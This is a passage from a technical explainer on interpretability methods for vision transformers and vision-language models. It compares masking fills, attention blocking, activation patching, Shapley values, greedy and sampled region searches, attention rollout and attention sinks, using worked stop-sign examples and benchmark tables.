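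Replacing hidden tokens with an average token keeps the sequence the same length, but a block of identical tokens is also unusual. Tokens taken from elsewhere in the same image can distort the result. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues copied some of an object's tokens into the positions around it, the models predicted a larger box for the object.

### Blocking attention

Attention blocking leaves a region's tokens in place but stops chosen tokens from reading them. Shi and colleagues write the change as

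softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M) V

where M is zero for every permitted connection and minus infinity for every blocked one. The softmax turns minus infinity into a weight of exactly zero, and the other weights grow so that they still sum to one. This makes it possible to cut one connection at a time, such as the one from the question to the dog, and to do so only in certain layers.

In *ATMAN*, an earlier method, Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023) weakened the connection without cutting it. They multiplied a token's attention scores by 0.1 in every layer, before the softmax, and measured how much less likely the original answer became. Because an object usually covers several patches, they also suppressed tokens with similar embeddings. They argued that weakening attention avoids the unnatural inputs that masking creates, and found that it worked better than masking a token outright.

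Multiplying an attention score by 0.1 doesn't always weaken the connection, because scores can be negative. If one token has a score of −2 and three others have scores of 0, the first token's weight is about 4%. Multiplying its score by 0.1 gives −0.2, which raises its weight to 21%. Adding minus infinity to the score avoids this problem.

Blocking attention to a region can show which layers of a model use information from it. Schaumlöffel and colleagues stopped all the tokens after the image from attending to the object's tokens, in four layers at a time. In LLaVA, this did the most harm in the early and middle layers and very little in the later ones. In InternVL, the middle and later layers mattered most. Blocking only one layer at a time hardly changed the models' ability to name objects, probably because the same information was available in a neighbouring layer. A test on single layers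 could therefore wrongly suggest that the object was unimportant.

Information about the object can also reach the question indirectly, because the surrounding image tokens can still attend to the object's tokens and the question's tokens can attend to the surrounding ones. When the researchers blocked the surrounding tokens as well, the models became even worse at locating the object.

Blocking a connection, like covering part of an image with a grey square, can disrupt a model by putting it in an unfamiliar state. Shi and colleagues provide some evidence that this disruption is usually limited. Preventing π0.5's action tokens from attending to the image cut its average success rate from 96.9% to 1.0%, but preventing them from attending to the instruction lowered it by only 1.3 percentage points, so blocking attention does not always break the model.

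Another of their results is harder to explain by lost information. On a set of long tasks, π0.5 normally succeeded 93.5% of the time. When they blocked attention between the image and the text while the model processed its input, success fell to zero. When they removed more information by also stopping the action tokens from attending to the text, success rose to 71.5%.

The text tokens, cut off from the image, had probably become misleading to the action tokens. This may be unusual, since the second block did not improve success on the other three sets of tasks. But it shows that even a fall to zero can come largely from the disruption the block causes.

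### Replacing hidden activations

The last option is to overwrite the model's internal states, or activations, with states from another run. This is called activation patching. *How Do VLMs Fail?* uses it to remove an object by substituting an average state. Izadi and colleagues do the opposite in a method they call CAAP, which adds one small part of an image to a blank one:

1. Run the classifier on the real image and store the state of every token at every layer.
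2. Do the same for a blank white image.
3. Choose a patch. In the blank image's run, replace the states of this patch and its eight neighbours with the stored states from the real image. Do this from the first layer until two-thirds of the way through the model, which is layer 16 of 24.
4. Recompute the class token, which can now read the nine real patches and the blank ones. After layer 16, let the nine patches update normally as well. The other patches keep their stored blank states throughout.
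5. Read the score for the class of interest, and repeat for every patch.

The model can score all the patches together if each patch has its own class token and these tokens can't attend to each other. The whole map then takes one run on the real image, one larger run with the extra class tokens, and one run on the blank image, whose results can be reused.

CAAP tests sufficiency. A high score means that a patch's internal states, with those of its neighbours, support the class when everything else is blank. Hiding the patch in the full image may still not lower the class score, since another patch may supply the same evidence, like the second mug in the earlier example.

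Each patch's internal state also contains information from other parts of the image. By layer 16, the state for a patch of plain fur may include information from the dog's face. Izadi and colleagues want some of this mixing, because in the early and middle layers patches attend mostly to others on the same object. They stop two-thirds of the way through the layers because later layers mix in more of the background. Patching a single token without its neighbours gave the worst results, probably because it supplied too little information.

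The researchers evaluated the maps with two standard tests on 500 photographs. The deletion test replaces the highest-ranked parts of the image first and tracks the class score, so a good map produces a low average score. The insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores the highest-ranked parts first, so a good map produces a high average score. The table compares CAAP with the best of ten other methods for each model and test.

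| Model | Deletion, CAAP | Deletion, best other | Insertion, CAAP | Insertion, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 42.67 | 48.57 | 73.42 | 71.83 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 34.35 | 44.27 | 75.88 | 75.83 |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 43.11 | 49.20 | 80.09 | 78.03 |
| DeiT3-L/16 | 31.56 | 31.81 | 64.84 | 69.49 |

CAAP clearly leads in deletion on three of the four models. Its lead in insertion is smaller, and on DeiT3 four other methods beat it. Putting the real patches' pixels on a blank image, without changing any activations, does almost as well in insertion. On CLIP, this scores 75.33 in insertion against CAAP's 75.88, but its deletion score is much worse, at 43.86 against 34.35. Using internal states therefore helps mostly in finding regions whose removal lowers the score. Both tests also rely on artificial fills, a constant colour for deletion and blur for insertion, so a map can score well because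 it matches how the model reacts to those fills.

Izadi and colleagues tried black, white, mean-coloured and two kinds of noisy blank images, and the deletion and insertion results barely changed. This is reassuring because the fill mattered so much for the robots. However, Izadi and colleagues acknowledge that mixing a few real patches with blank ones produces a combination of states that the model would not normally encounter.

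Schaumlöffel and colleagues used activation patching to find which attention heads carry information about an object. They ran a VLM on a photograph and on a version with the object replaced by generated background, then copied one head's output from the first run into the second. They measured the effect with perplexity, which is lower when the correct answer is more probable:

MF = (P_removed − P_patched) / (P_removed − P_original)

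If removing the object raises perplexity from 2 to 6, and restoring one head lowers it to 4, then MF is 0.5 because restoring that head reversed half of the increase. Across 50 images, only a few heads had large MF values, mostly in layers 11–16 of LLaVA and 16–22 of InternVL. Many heads, especially in InternVL, had negative values, meaning that restoring their original output made the correct answer less likely. The researchers suggest that some restored activations were incompatible with the edited image. Replacing activations can therefore disrupt the model's output, as a badly chosen fill can.

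### Using at least two fills

No fill is neutral, so an experimenter should hide every region with at least two fills that are likely to fail in different ways. A sensible pair is a flat mean colour and a generated background. The mean colour adds an unnatural patch but no new objects, while the generated background looks natural but may restore hidden content that the rest of the scene suggests. Black and grey make a poor pair because both leave a flat patch with the same shape and sharp edges.

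Each fill also needs a matched control, a random region of similar size and position hidden in the same way. The experimenter subtracts the control's score drop from the tested region's drop, separately for each fill. A clearly positive difference for both fills is good evidence that the model relies on the region. If the difference is positive for only one, the experimenter should report both results and look for the reason. For example, if only the flat colour produces a large drop, the mask itself may have caused it, or the generated background may have put the object back.

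For a VLM, it is safest to hide or replace a region in the pixels, before the encoder can spread the region's content to other tokens, and to do so in every copy of the image the model receives.

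## Scoring many regions when evidence is shared or repeated

A map of a whole image needs a score for every region, but the effect of hiding one region can depend on which others are still visible. Suppose someone asks a VLM about a street photograph that shows two stop signs. For the one-sign question, "Is there a stop sign?", either sign is enough for "yes". For the two-sign question, "Are there at least two stop signs?", the model needs both. Let the answer's score be 1 when the visible regions support "yes" and 0 when they don't. Hiding one sign doesn't change this score for the one-sign question but lowers it by 1 for the two-sign question. Hiding both lowers it by 1 for either question.

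*Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes methods that hide parts of an input in terms of how they hide those parts, which score they read, and how they summarise the scores from many partly hidden inputs. Summarising is difficult because n regions can be shown or hidden in 2ⁿ combinations. Let N be the set of all n regions, and v(S) the score when only the regions in S are visible. Each method tests only some of the sets S. The computation it needs is measured in forward passes, which are complete runs of the model on one version of the image.

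### Hiding one region at a time

The simplest procedure is a sweep:

1. Run the model on the full image and record v(N).
2. Hide one region, run the model again and record the score drop.
3. Restore that region and move to the next.

Masking each patch of a 196-patch vision transformer in turn takes 197 forward passes, including one for the unmasked image. A sliding square needs more if it moves in small steps. For example, a 64-pixel square that moves 8 pixels at a time across a 224-pixel image has 21 × 21 = 441 positions. Repeating the masking with a second fill roughly doubles either figure.

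For the one-sign question, the sweep gives both signs a score of zero, the same as a patch of sky. *Explaining by Removing* warns that this can happen to any group of correlated features, even when the group as a whole is important.

Repeating the sweep doesn't necessarily help. *Don't Just Look, Intervene* (2026) describes a search that alters each proposed region in turn and selects the most important one, then repeats this until no remaining region lowers the likelihood of the correct answer when altered. For the one-sign question, altering either sign alone doesn't lower that likelihood, so the search would stop without selecting anything unless one of the proposed regions contained both signs.

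### Averaging over random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide many parts of the image at once. Their procedure is:

1. Fill a 7 × 7 grid with zeros and ones at random, each equally likely.
2. Enlarge the grid smoothly and shift it by a random amount, which gives a mask with soft edges.
3. Multiply the image by the mask, so that the hidden parts turn black, and run the model.
4. Repeat with thousands of masks, then average the scores for each pixel, giving more weight to masks that leave the pixel visible.

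With K masks M₁ to M_K, the importance of pixel λ is

I(λ) = (1 / (K · E[M])) Σᵢ f(x ⊙ Mᵢ) Mᵢ(λ)

Here f(x ⊙ Mᵢ) is the model's score on the image under mask i, Mᵢ(λ) is the visibility of pixel λ from 0 to 1, and E[M] is the average visibility, 0.5. The result estimates the average score when pixel λ is visible.

Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one convolutional classifier and 8,000 for another. They needed this many because the average is noisy. If the score has a standard deviation of 0.3 across 4,000 masked images, the average over the roughly 2,000 that show a given pixel has a standard error of about 0.007, which can hide a small effect. Some of their maps still contained background noise.

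On the ResNet-50 classifier, RISE scored better than the 64-pixel sliding square in both the insertion test (0.727 against 0.662) and the deletion test (0.108 against 0.142, where lower is better). It used about 18 times as many forward passes.

RISE can detect the repeated sign that the sweep misses. For the one-sign question, the score is 1 in every mask that shows the left sign and in three-quarters of all masks, so the left sign gets 1 and a patch of sky gets 0.75. For the two-sign question, the left sign gets 0.5 and the sky gets 0.25. The difference is 0.25 for both questions, so the two maps look identical after rescaling for display.

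Random masking understates each region's importance when the model needs many regions together. If it needs five, only one mask in 32 shows them all. Each region then scores only about 0.03 higher than the sky, although hiding that region alone in the full image would lower the model's output by 1.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. To apply it to an image, imagine starting with everything hidden and revealing the regions one by one in a random order. A region's Shapley value is the average change in the score at the moment of its reveal, taken over all possible orders:

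φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain region i, and |S| is the number of regions in S.

For the one-sign question, revealing the left sign raises the score from 0 to 1 only if the right sign is still hidden. For the two-sign question, it does so only if the right sign is already visible. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so each sign has a Shapley value of one half for both questions. These values correctly split the credit equally, but cannot show whether the signs are interchangeable or both necessary.

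Exact Shapley values for n regions require running the model on all 2ⁿ sets of regions, which is over a million sets for 20 regions. Sampling random orders takes fewer passes, but 100 orders of 50 regions still take about 4,900.

The values also depend on how an absent region is defined. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish replacing hidden features with reference values from averaging over plausible contents given what is still visible. In general, the two give the same Shapley values only if the features are independent, and neighbouring parts of a photograph are rarely independent. Sarpong and Commey also cite a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some disagreement is expected because the methods compute different quantities.

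### Hiding a region and showing it alone

Testing each region for both necessity and sufficiency reveals the difference that the Shapley value conceals.

| Region | Drop when hidden | Score when shown alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of sky | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One of two signs, either is enough | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| One of two signs, both are necessary | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| The only sign, enough by itself | 1 | 1 | 1 |

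Running both tests on all 196 patches takes 394 passes, including one on the full image and one on a blank image. Real scores fall between 0 and 1. A small region on a blank background is an unusual input, so a low score for a region shown alone needs checking with a different background fill.

Even these two tests together can miss evidence. Suppose the photograph has three stop signs and the question is still whether there are at least two. Hiding one sign doesn't lower the score because two are left, and showing one alone gives a score of 0. Each sign therefore scores the same as a patch of sky in both tests, although its Shapley value is one third. Testing regions in pairs would detect the signs, but 196 patches form 19,110 pairs, and other evidence may only affect the score in groups of three or more.

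### Masks learned by gradient

An experimenter with access to the model's internals can use gradients, which show how small changes to the mask affect the score, to improve a mask step by step. Fong and Vedaldi introduced a method of this kind in 2017. It looks for a small area whose removal or blurring lowers the score. *Explaining by Removing* writes the goal as finding the set S that minimises

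v(N without S) + λ|S|

where λ is a penalty for each hidden region. In practice, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1 at each location, so that its gradient exists. Other methods look for a small set to keep, by maximising v(S) − λ|S|.

With a penalty of 0.1, the two goals select different signs:

| Question | Best set to hide | Best set to keep |
|---|---|---|
| One-sign question | Both signs | One sign |
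| Two-sign question | One sign | Both signs |

For the one-sign question, hiding one sign gives 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, while hiding both gives a lower total, 0 + 0.2 = 0.2. A mask that marks only one sign therefore doesn't show that the other was irrelevant. The gradient can also be zero at the start, because fading the left sign changes nothing while the right one is fully visible.

Each step of gradient-based mask optimisation takes a forward and a backward pass, and the backward pass uses a lot of memory. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model, *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* measured 96.9 GB of memory use for IGOS++, which is a method of this kind, and 17.7 GB for a search that uses only forward passes.

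*VISION DIFFMASK* (Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues, 2023) trains small networks, called gates, to predict a mask from the hidden states of a vision transformer. The training keeps as few patches as possible while limiting how far the class probabilities can move from those on the full image. The method also learns the fill that replaces the hidden patches. Once the gates are trained, a new image needs only one pass through the classifier, rather than a separate mask optimisation.

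The Vision DiffMask paper tested its method on a vision transformer that counts the red squares in a 3 × 3 grid. The red squares are enough to get the answer, and so are the other squares, since subtracting their number from nine gives the same count. Vision DiffMask consistently marked one of these two sets, while three other methods sometimes failed to. Its mask shows only that a set is sufficient, so the model may have used the other set when it saw the full grid.

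On small photographs of objects and animals, the masks had sharp boundaries but almost no ranking within them. The researchers removed parts of each image in order of rating and measured the area under the classifier's accuracy curve. When they removed the lowest-rated parts first, accuracy held up better than with any rival method, with an area of 21.8 against 17.8 for the next best. When they removed the highest-rated parts first, where a smaller area is better, the area was 12.9, against 9.8 for the best rival. They attribute this weaker result to the lack of ranking, because the mask marks a whole aeroplane equally and the first patch removed is therefore almost random. The method also sometimes left out plain patches of the main object.

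### Greedy search with two terms

*Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* introduces EAGLE, which ranks regions for a VLM's answer. It divides the image into segments and starts with an empty set S. At each step it tries adding every remaining segment and keeps the one that most increases

F(S) = p(answer with only S visible) + [1 − p(answer with S hidden)]

For a longer answer, it adds up these terms over the chosen tokens while keeping the original wording fixed. The first term measures sufficiency and the second measures necessity.

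A search that used only the sufficiency term would have trouble with both sign questions. For the one-sign question, the second sign would add nothing once the first was chosen, so it would rank no higher than the sky. For the two-sign question, neither sign would help by itself, so the first choice would be arbitrary. With both terms, each sign adds exactly 1 to F for either question, and the search finds both signs.

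Because these gains are equal, F cannot distinguish the two questions any more than the Shapley value can, but its separate terms can. After the search has selected one sign, the sufficiency term is 1 and the necessity term is 0 for the one-sign question, while these values are reversed for the two-sign question. Experimenters should therefore report both terms as well as their sum.

Results for captions from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL show what each term contributes:

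| Terms in the objective | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency only | 0.698 | 0.525 |
| Necessity only | 0.618 | 0.461 |
| Both | 0.701 | 0.460 |

The best results from two gradient-based methods on the same task were 0.561 for insertion and 0.507 for deletion. Part of EAGLE's lead comes from its search optimising almost the same probabilities that these tests measure. A more independent test checked whether the highest-rated point for a word lay inside the box around the object the word named. EAGLE succeeded in 77.9% of cases, compared with 67.3% for the best of three other methods.

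The same search can find regions that mislead a model. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* took wrong answers to questions such as "Is there a cell phone in the image?" and searched for regions that affected the correct answer. Hiding at most 10% of the regions corrected 74–80% of the errors across four models, while no other method exceeded 43%. In one case, the misleading region was a reflective surface that resembled a phone screen. The search needs the correct answer as its target, so it can only explain errors that are already known.

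Greedy search takes a lot of compute. For n regions, it tests n(n + 1)/2 sets, and each set takes two passes, one for each term. With 64 regions, that comes to 4,160 passes.

### When greedy search has no good first step

With three stop signs and the two-sign question, adding any one sign to the empty set leaves F unchanged, but adding a second increases it by 2. Greedy search gives no preference to a sign at the first step, because a sign increases F only when another is already in the set.

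Greedy search has a performance guarantee when the objective is submodular, meaning that a region never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. In *PhaseWin*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that the sum of sufficiency and necessity is never submodular, except in the trivial case where each region adds a fixed amount regardless of the others.

The reason is that the first term of F for a set uses the same masked image as the second term for everything outside that set. As a result, a region adds exactly as much when it comes first as when it comes last. If its gain could never rise as other regions were added before it, the gain would have to be constant. With three signs, however, a given sign adds 0 if it comes first, 2 if it comes second and 0 if it comes third.

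*Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* uses a weaker guarantee, that greedy search reaches at least a fraction 1 − e^(−γ) of the best possible value. Here γ measures how well the separate gains of regions predict their joint gain. In the three-sign example γ is 0, so the guaranteed fraction is also 0. Greedy search may still do well on ordinary photographs, but the evidence for this is experimental.

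PhaseWin is a faster version of greedy search. It scores all the remaining regions, accepts the best one and then rescores only the leading candidates for a while before scoring every remaining region again. It also permanently discards regions with very small gains. This could remove a region that matters only in combination with others, so PhaseWin uses a very low threshold. The comparison with other methods used 5,000 images that a CLIP vision transformer classified correctly, with 50 segments per image. The table includes HSIC, which measures the statistical dependence between the masks and the score.

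| Method | Forward passes | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 5,000 | 0.636 | 0.316 |
| HSIC | 1,536 | 0.676 | 0.262 |
| Greedy search | 1,736 | 0.824 | 0.139 |
| PhaseWin | 872 | 0.799 | 0.163 |

PhaseWin uses half as many passes as greedy search and does only slightly worse in each test. RISE uses the most passes and does worst, but it produces a map from random masks and wasn't designed to find the best order.

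### Searching for a set of fixed size

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, point out that many uses need only a small set of regions, not a ranking of all of them. Their method, TRACE, searches for the k regions that give the highest score when everything else is hidden:

1. Divide the image into 64 segments and give them equal weights.
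2. Draw 32 random sets of exactly k segments, favouring segments with higher weights.
3. Run the model on each set with the rest of the image hidden.
4. Raise the weights of segments that appear often in the seven best sets, and lower the others.
5. Repeat for five rounds and return the best set found.

The search takes at most 160 passes. Because it tests whole sets, it can find evidence that works only in combination. A random set of 8 segments out of 64 contains at least two of three given segments about 4% of the time. In the three-sign example, the first 32 sets would therefore have a 72% chance of including one that scores 1.

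Gu and colleagues used TRACE to correct wrong answers to yes-or-no questions about objects. With k set to 10 and one mask per question, TRACE corrected 255 of 270 errors (94.4%) by a small Qwen2.5-VL model and 288 of 300 (96.0%) by LLaVA-1.5. The better of two gradient-based methods corrected 72.6% and 70.3%, respectively, even though it could use a series of masks per question.

These success rates don't mean that the chosen regions caused the original errors, because the search again uses the correct answer as its target. If a model wrongly says that an image contains a snowboard, hiding 54 of the 64 segments may produce "no" simply because little of the picture is left. A good control would draw 160 random sets of ten segments and keep the best one.

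TRACE can also provide a starting set for greedy search. On 100 images, this raised the insertion score from 0.839 to 0.872 and cut the average number of passes from 4,112 to 3,733. Starting from a random set lowered the insertion score to about 0.826, so the choice of starting set mattered. The deletion score worsened slightly with TRACE, rising from 0.108 to 0.120, probably because TRACE optimises only sufficiency.

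The choice of k affects which regions the search selects, as well as how many. On average, only 43% of the regions in a four-region set were among the top four when the search looked for eight. Several different sets may be sufficient, or the search may be stopping at imperfect answers. Repeating the search with the same k and new random draws would help distinguish these explanations. Different sets with equally high scores would suggest repeated evidence.

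### Choosing the size and shape of regions

Hiding small regions one at a time understates evidence that is spread out. Suppose a zebra covers 16 patches and the model can recognise it from any ten. Hiding any one patch doesn't lower the model's score for "zebra", but hiding all 16 lowers it a lot. Adding up the individual drops therefore doesn't give the effect of hiding the patches together.

Masking large regions detects spread-out evidence but locates it less precisely. If the model relies on an 8-pixel logo, masking a 64-pixel square lowers the score wherever the square covers the logo. The map then shows a patch of high values about as wide as the square, most of which is irrelevant.

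Fine regions also make searches much slower. A greedy search with both terms would need over 600,000 passes for an image with 784 tokens. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) limits the computation needed to test an existing ranking by dividing the ranked tokens into at most 20 groups and blurring the corresponding parts of the image one group at a time. This shows whether the ranking is good overall, but not which token within a group mattered.

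A regular grid gives regions of equal size, which makes their score drops easier to compare. Its lines can follow token borders, so that no token contains both hidden and visible pixels. However, a grid often splits an object across several regions, some of which also include background.

EAGLE and TRACE instead use superpixels, segments of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. Superpixels follow the edges of objects more closely, but they can merge a grey sign with a grey wall or split a spotted coat into many pieces. They also vary in size and can reveal an object's outline, as the giraffe-shaped mask did. Petsiuk and colleagues argue that relying on superpixels can cause an explanation to identify the wrong regions.

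The exact number of segments may not matter much within a moderate range. When EAGLE used 36, 50 and 64 segments for the same captions, its insertion scores were 0.687, 0.690 and 0.701, and its deletion scores hardly changed. Searching 64 segments takes about three times as many passes as searching 36.

Coarse-to-fine search starts with large regions and divides only the important ones. On a 16 × 16 grid, an experimenter could begin with 16 large squares, keep the two with the largest drops, split each into four, and repeat the process once. This takes 32 masked runs instead of 256. An attention map can also shorten the list of squares to test.

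If masking a large square clearly lowers the score but masking any one of its four parts does not, the evidence is probably repeated or spread out within the square. The experimenter should then stop dividing the square and report it whole. Evidence repeated in two large squares is a more serious problem, because masking either one alone doesn't lower the score, so the search discards both. Showing the model each large square alone before discarding it would catch many of these cases.

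Gu and colleagues tested CoPAIR, a coarse-to-fine method that combines 64 segments into about 16 groups. It scores each group alone, then scores the most promising groups in pairs, and then returns to the fine segments. On a convolutional version of CLIP, greedy search reached an insertion score of 0.704 when it started from CoPAIR's groups and 0.685 from a TRACE set. When the researchers used the groups directly to correct the two VLMs' errors, they succeeded in 84.4% and 82.7% of cases, well below TRACE. They attribute the lower success rates to the coarse groups, which can include background and redundant parts along with the useful evidence.

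### Choosing a method

For most images, it makes sense to start by hiding each region and then showing it alone, because both tests take little compute and are easy to interpret. If hiding the whole object has a large effect but no single part has a large effect when hidden or shown alone, the next step is to search over sets of regions. In the table, n is the number of regions.

| Method | Question answered | Forward passes | Typical failure |
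|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding one region at a time | Does the score fall if only this region is missing? | n + 1 | Misses repeated evidence |
| Showing one region at a time | Is this region enough by itself? | n + 1 | Misses evidence that needs other regions |
| RISE | What is the average score when this region is visible? | About 4,000–8,000 | Noisy maps, and weak results for evidence with many parts |
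| Shapley values | How much does revealing this region add on average? | 2ⁿ for exact values, often thousands with sampling | Gives repeated and jointly necessary regions the same value |
| Mask learned for one image | Which small set lowers the score when hidden, or keeps it high when shown? | One forward and one backward pass per step | May mark only one of two important regions |
| Vision DiffMask | Which few patches preserve the class probabilities? | 1 after training | Hardly ranks the patches it keeps |
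| EAGLE | Which regions, in order, are most sufficient and necessary together? | n(n + 1) | Can miss regions that matter only in combination |
| TRACE | Which k regions best support the answer by themselves? | Up to 160 | Result depends on k, and other sufficient sets may exist |

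## What an attention map records and what it leaves out

A search over sets of regions can take thousands of forward passes, whereas a transformer computes its attention weights every time it runs. An attention map shows some of these weights over the image. Viewers can't tell from the map alone which weights were used, and the weights leave out much of what determines a region's effect on the model's output.

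### Making the map

An experimenter first has to choose which tokens' attention to map. In a vision transformer this is usually the class token. In a VLM it could be every token in the question, one word such as "frisbee", or the last token before the answer. Each choice can give a different map of the same image.

Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, average over the whole question and over all the heads in a layer:

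aⱼ = (1 / (H · |Q|)) Σₕ Σᵢ αₕ(i, j)

rⱼ = aⱼ / (the sum of a over all image tokens)

Here αₕ(i, j) is the weight from question token i to image token j in head h, H is the number of heads, and |Q| is the number of question tokens. The map displays rⱼ, token j's share of the attention that reaches the image. If 784 image tokens shared the attention evenly, each would have about 0.13%.

Dividing each region's attention by the image's total hides how little attention the image may receive overall. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a single text token receives 57% of the question's attention, averaged over the layers examined, so the image gets at most 43%, but the map would look the same if the image got 4% spread over its regions in the same proportions.

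Averaging over heads can hide a strong pattern in one of them. The chest X-ray head described earlier put 34.6% of its attention on a corner annotation. If the other eleven heads in its layer spread their attention evenly over 196 patches, the layer's average for that corner is 3.4%. The choice of layer also matters. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a six-layer transformer on text and found that its attention weights were almost uniform above the third layer.

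### Weight and effect in a single layer

An attention weight multiplies a value vector, so a patch's contribution depends on both. Suppose a single head reads two patches, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. What matters for the score is how far each patch's value vector points in the direction that raises it. Let this be 0.1 for the first patch and 5.0 for the second. The score is then

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 5.0 = 0.09 + 0.50 = 0.59

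The map shows the first patch as nine times as important, but the second contributes over five times as much. Removing a patch can mean setting its value to zero or blocking attention to it, and these have very different effects:

| Change | New score | Score drop |
|---|---|---|
| Set the first patch's value to zero | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Block attention to the first patch | 5.00 | −4.41 |
| Set the second patch's value to zero | 0.09 | 0.50 |
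| Block attention to the second patch | 0.10 | 0.49 |

Blocking attention to the first patch sends all the weight to the second, because the weights must still sum to one. In general, blocking a patch with weight a and value v lowers a score s by

a(v − s) / (1 − a)

The drop is positive only if the patch's value v is greater than s, the average of everything the head reads. Blocking therefore measures a patch relative to that average, while setting its value to zero measures its own contribution. The two results are close when the patch's weight is small and its value is large, as for the second patch. They can have opposite signs when one patch holds most of the weight.

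An attention weight is also never negative, so it can't show whether a patch raised or lowered the score. A patch with a weight of 0.6 and a value of −2 lowers the score by 1.2, yet it looks like the best evidence on the map. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, tested for this by removing the input with the largest weight and recording whether the model became more confident in its original answer. They compared nine explanation methods on six kinds of task, including questions about images. Raw attention was among the worst. Attention multiplied by the length of the value vector also did badly, which makes sense because a length is never negative either. Attention multiplied by a gradient did much better.

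Even a signed contribution covers only what passes through the attention step. The layer adds the attention output to each token's previous state. If that state is a vector of length 20 and the attention output has length 1, an attention weight of 0.9 may make little difference. The small network that then processes each token can amplify or cancel the addition. None of this appears in the map, which also leaves out the image features that Qwen3-VL adds directly to its first language layers.

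### Following attention through the layers

The largest gap comes from earlier layers. By the time the class token attends to a patch of grass, the grass token may already contain information about a dog. Abnar and Zuidema's method, attention rollout, tries to trace the weights back to the original patches. For each layer l, it averages the attention matrix over heads and mixes it equally with the identity matrix I, which represents each token's previous state:

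Âₗ = ½ Aₗ + ½ I

It then multiplies the matrices for all L layers:

Rollout = Â_L × … × Â₂ × Â₁

Suppose in the first of two layers the grass token gives all its attention to the dog, while the class token attends only to itself. In the second layer, the class token gives all its attention to the grass. A raw map of the second layer shows only grass. In rollout, the grass token is half grass and half dog after the first layer, and the class token then takes half its content from the grass token. The dog and the grass therefore each get a weight of 0.25, and the class token gets a weight of 0.5.

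In a small text model, rollout's final-layer ranking of words had a correlation of 0.71 with the effect of blanking out each word, compared with 0.29 for raw attention.

The equal mix is a convention, and a real layer may keep far more of the old state than it adds. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats the result as a description of how attention spreads, which can differ from how the hidden states change. Rollout also ignores the value vectors, so in the two-patch example it would still score the first patch nine times as high as the second. It doesn't use the output either. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that a vision transformer's rollout map is the same whichever class has the highest logit, so a photograph of a dog and a cat gets the same map for either answer.

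Models that generate text cause a further problem, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Abnar and Zuidema expected this restriction to bias rollout towards the start of the sequence. When Deiseroth and colleagues adapted rollout to a generative VLM, they instead found large artefacts on the last two image patches, which they suspected came from the same restriction. Whatever the cause, a patch in such a map may be bright because of its position in the sequence.

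### Weighting attention by its gradient

To get a map for a particular answer, the method has to use that answer's score. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, did this by combining gradients with relevance scores, which they passed backwards from the chosen class through every layer. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, replaced the relevance scores with the attention weights themselves, which is simpler. For a model that uses only self-attention, the procedure is:

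1. Run the model and store the attention matrix A of every head.
2. Choose a score y, such as the logit for "dog", and compute its gradient ∂y/∂A, which measures how much y would change if each weight rose slightly.
3. Multiply each weight by its gradient, set negative products to zero and average over the heads:

   Ā = mean over heads of (∂y/∂A ⊙ A)⁺

4. Start with R = I and update it from the first layer to the last:

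   R ← R + Ā R

5. Read the row of R that belongs to the class token, which gives one number for each patch.

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and the plus sign means keeping only positive results. Computing the map takes one forward and one backward pass, and the result depends on the chosen class.

In the two-patch example, the gradient with respect to each weight is the patch's value, 0.1 or 5.0. Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives 0.09 and 0.50, exactly the two contributions. This works because the example's score is a weighted sum. In a full model, the gradient describes only the effect of a tiny change, so it can be close to zero for a region that matters a lot when hidden, such as one of two stop signs when either is enough.

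Setting negative products to zero also removes regions that count against the answer from the map. If a patch adds 0.4 to the score through one head and subtracts 0.4 through another, its net effect is zero, but the method replaces the negative value with zero and gives the patch an average of 0.2. Sarpong and Commey classify all gradient-based attributions as measures of association, which support causal claims only under further assumptions.

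### Attention sinks

Some tokens receive a large attention weight on almost every input. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) defines an attention sink as a token that gets a lot of attention but contributes little to the task. In vision transformers, sinks are typically plain background patches, so the brightest spot on an attention map can be an empty stretch of wall.

Zhang and colleagues looked for sinks in ten VLMs, using images with a known bounding box around the relevant object. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the box and received at least 100 times an even share of the attention. In seven models, sinks received between 24% and 81% of the attention on the image in the layer where they were strongest. The amount of attention sinks receive seems to depend more on the language model than on the vision encoder. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have the same encoder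 but different language models, and sinks received 2% of the attention in one and 24% in the other.

Language models have a similar sink among their text tokens, one that attracts attention whatever the question. Zhang and colleagues found that the keys of image sinks point in the same direction as that token's key. They used this to remove the sinks:

kⱼ ← kⱼ − (kⱼ·u − m) u

Here kⱼ is the sink's key, u is the unit vector in the direction of the text sink's key, and m is the median of k·u over the image tokens. The edit leaves the sink's value vector unchanged and removes only the unusual amount of attention the sink attracts.

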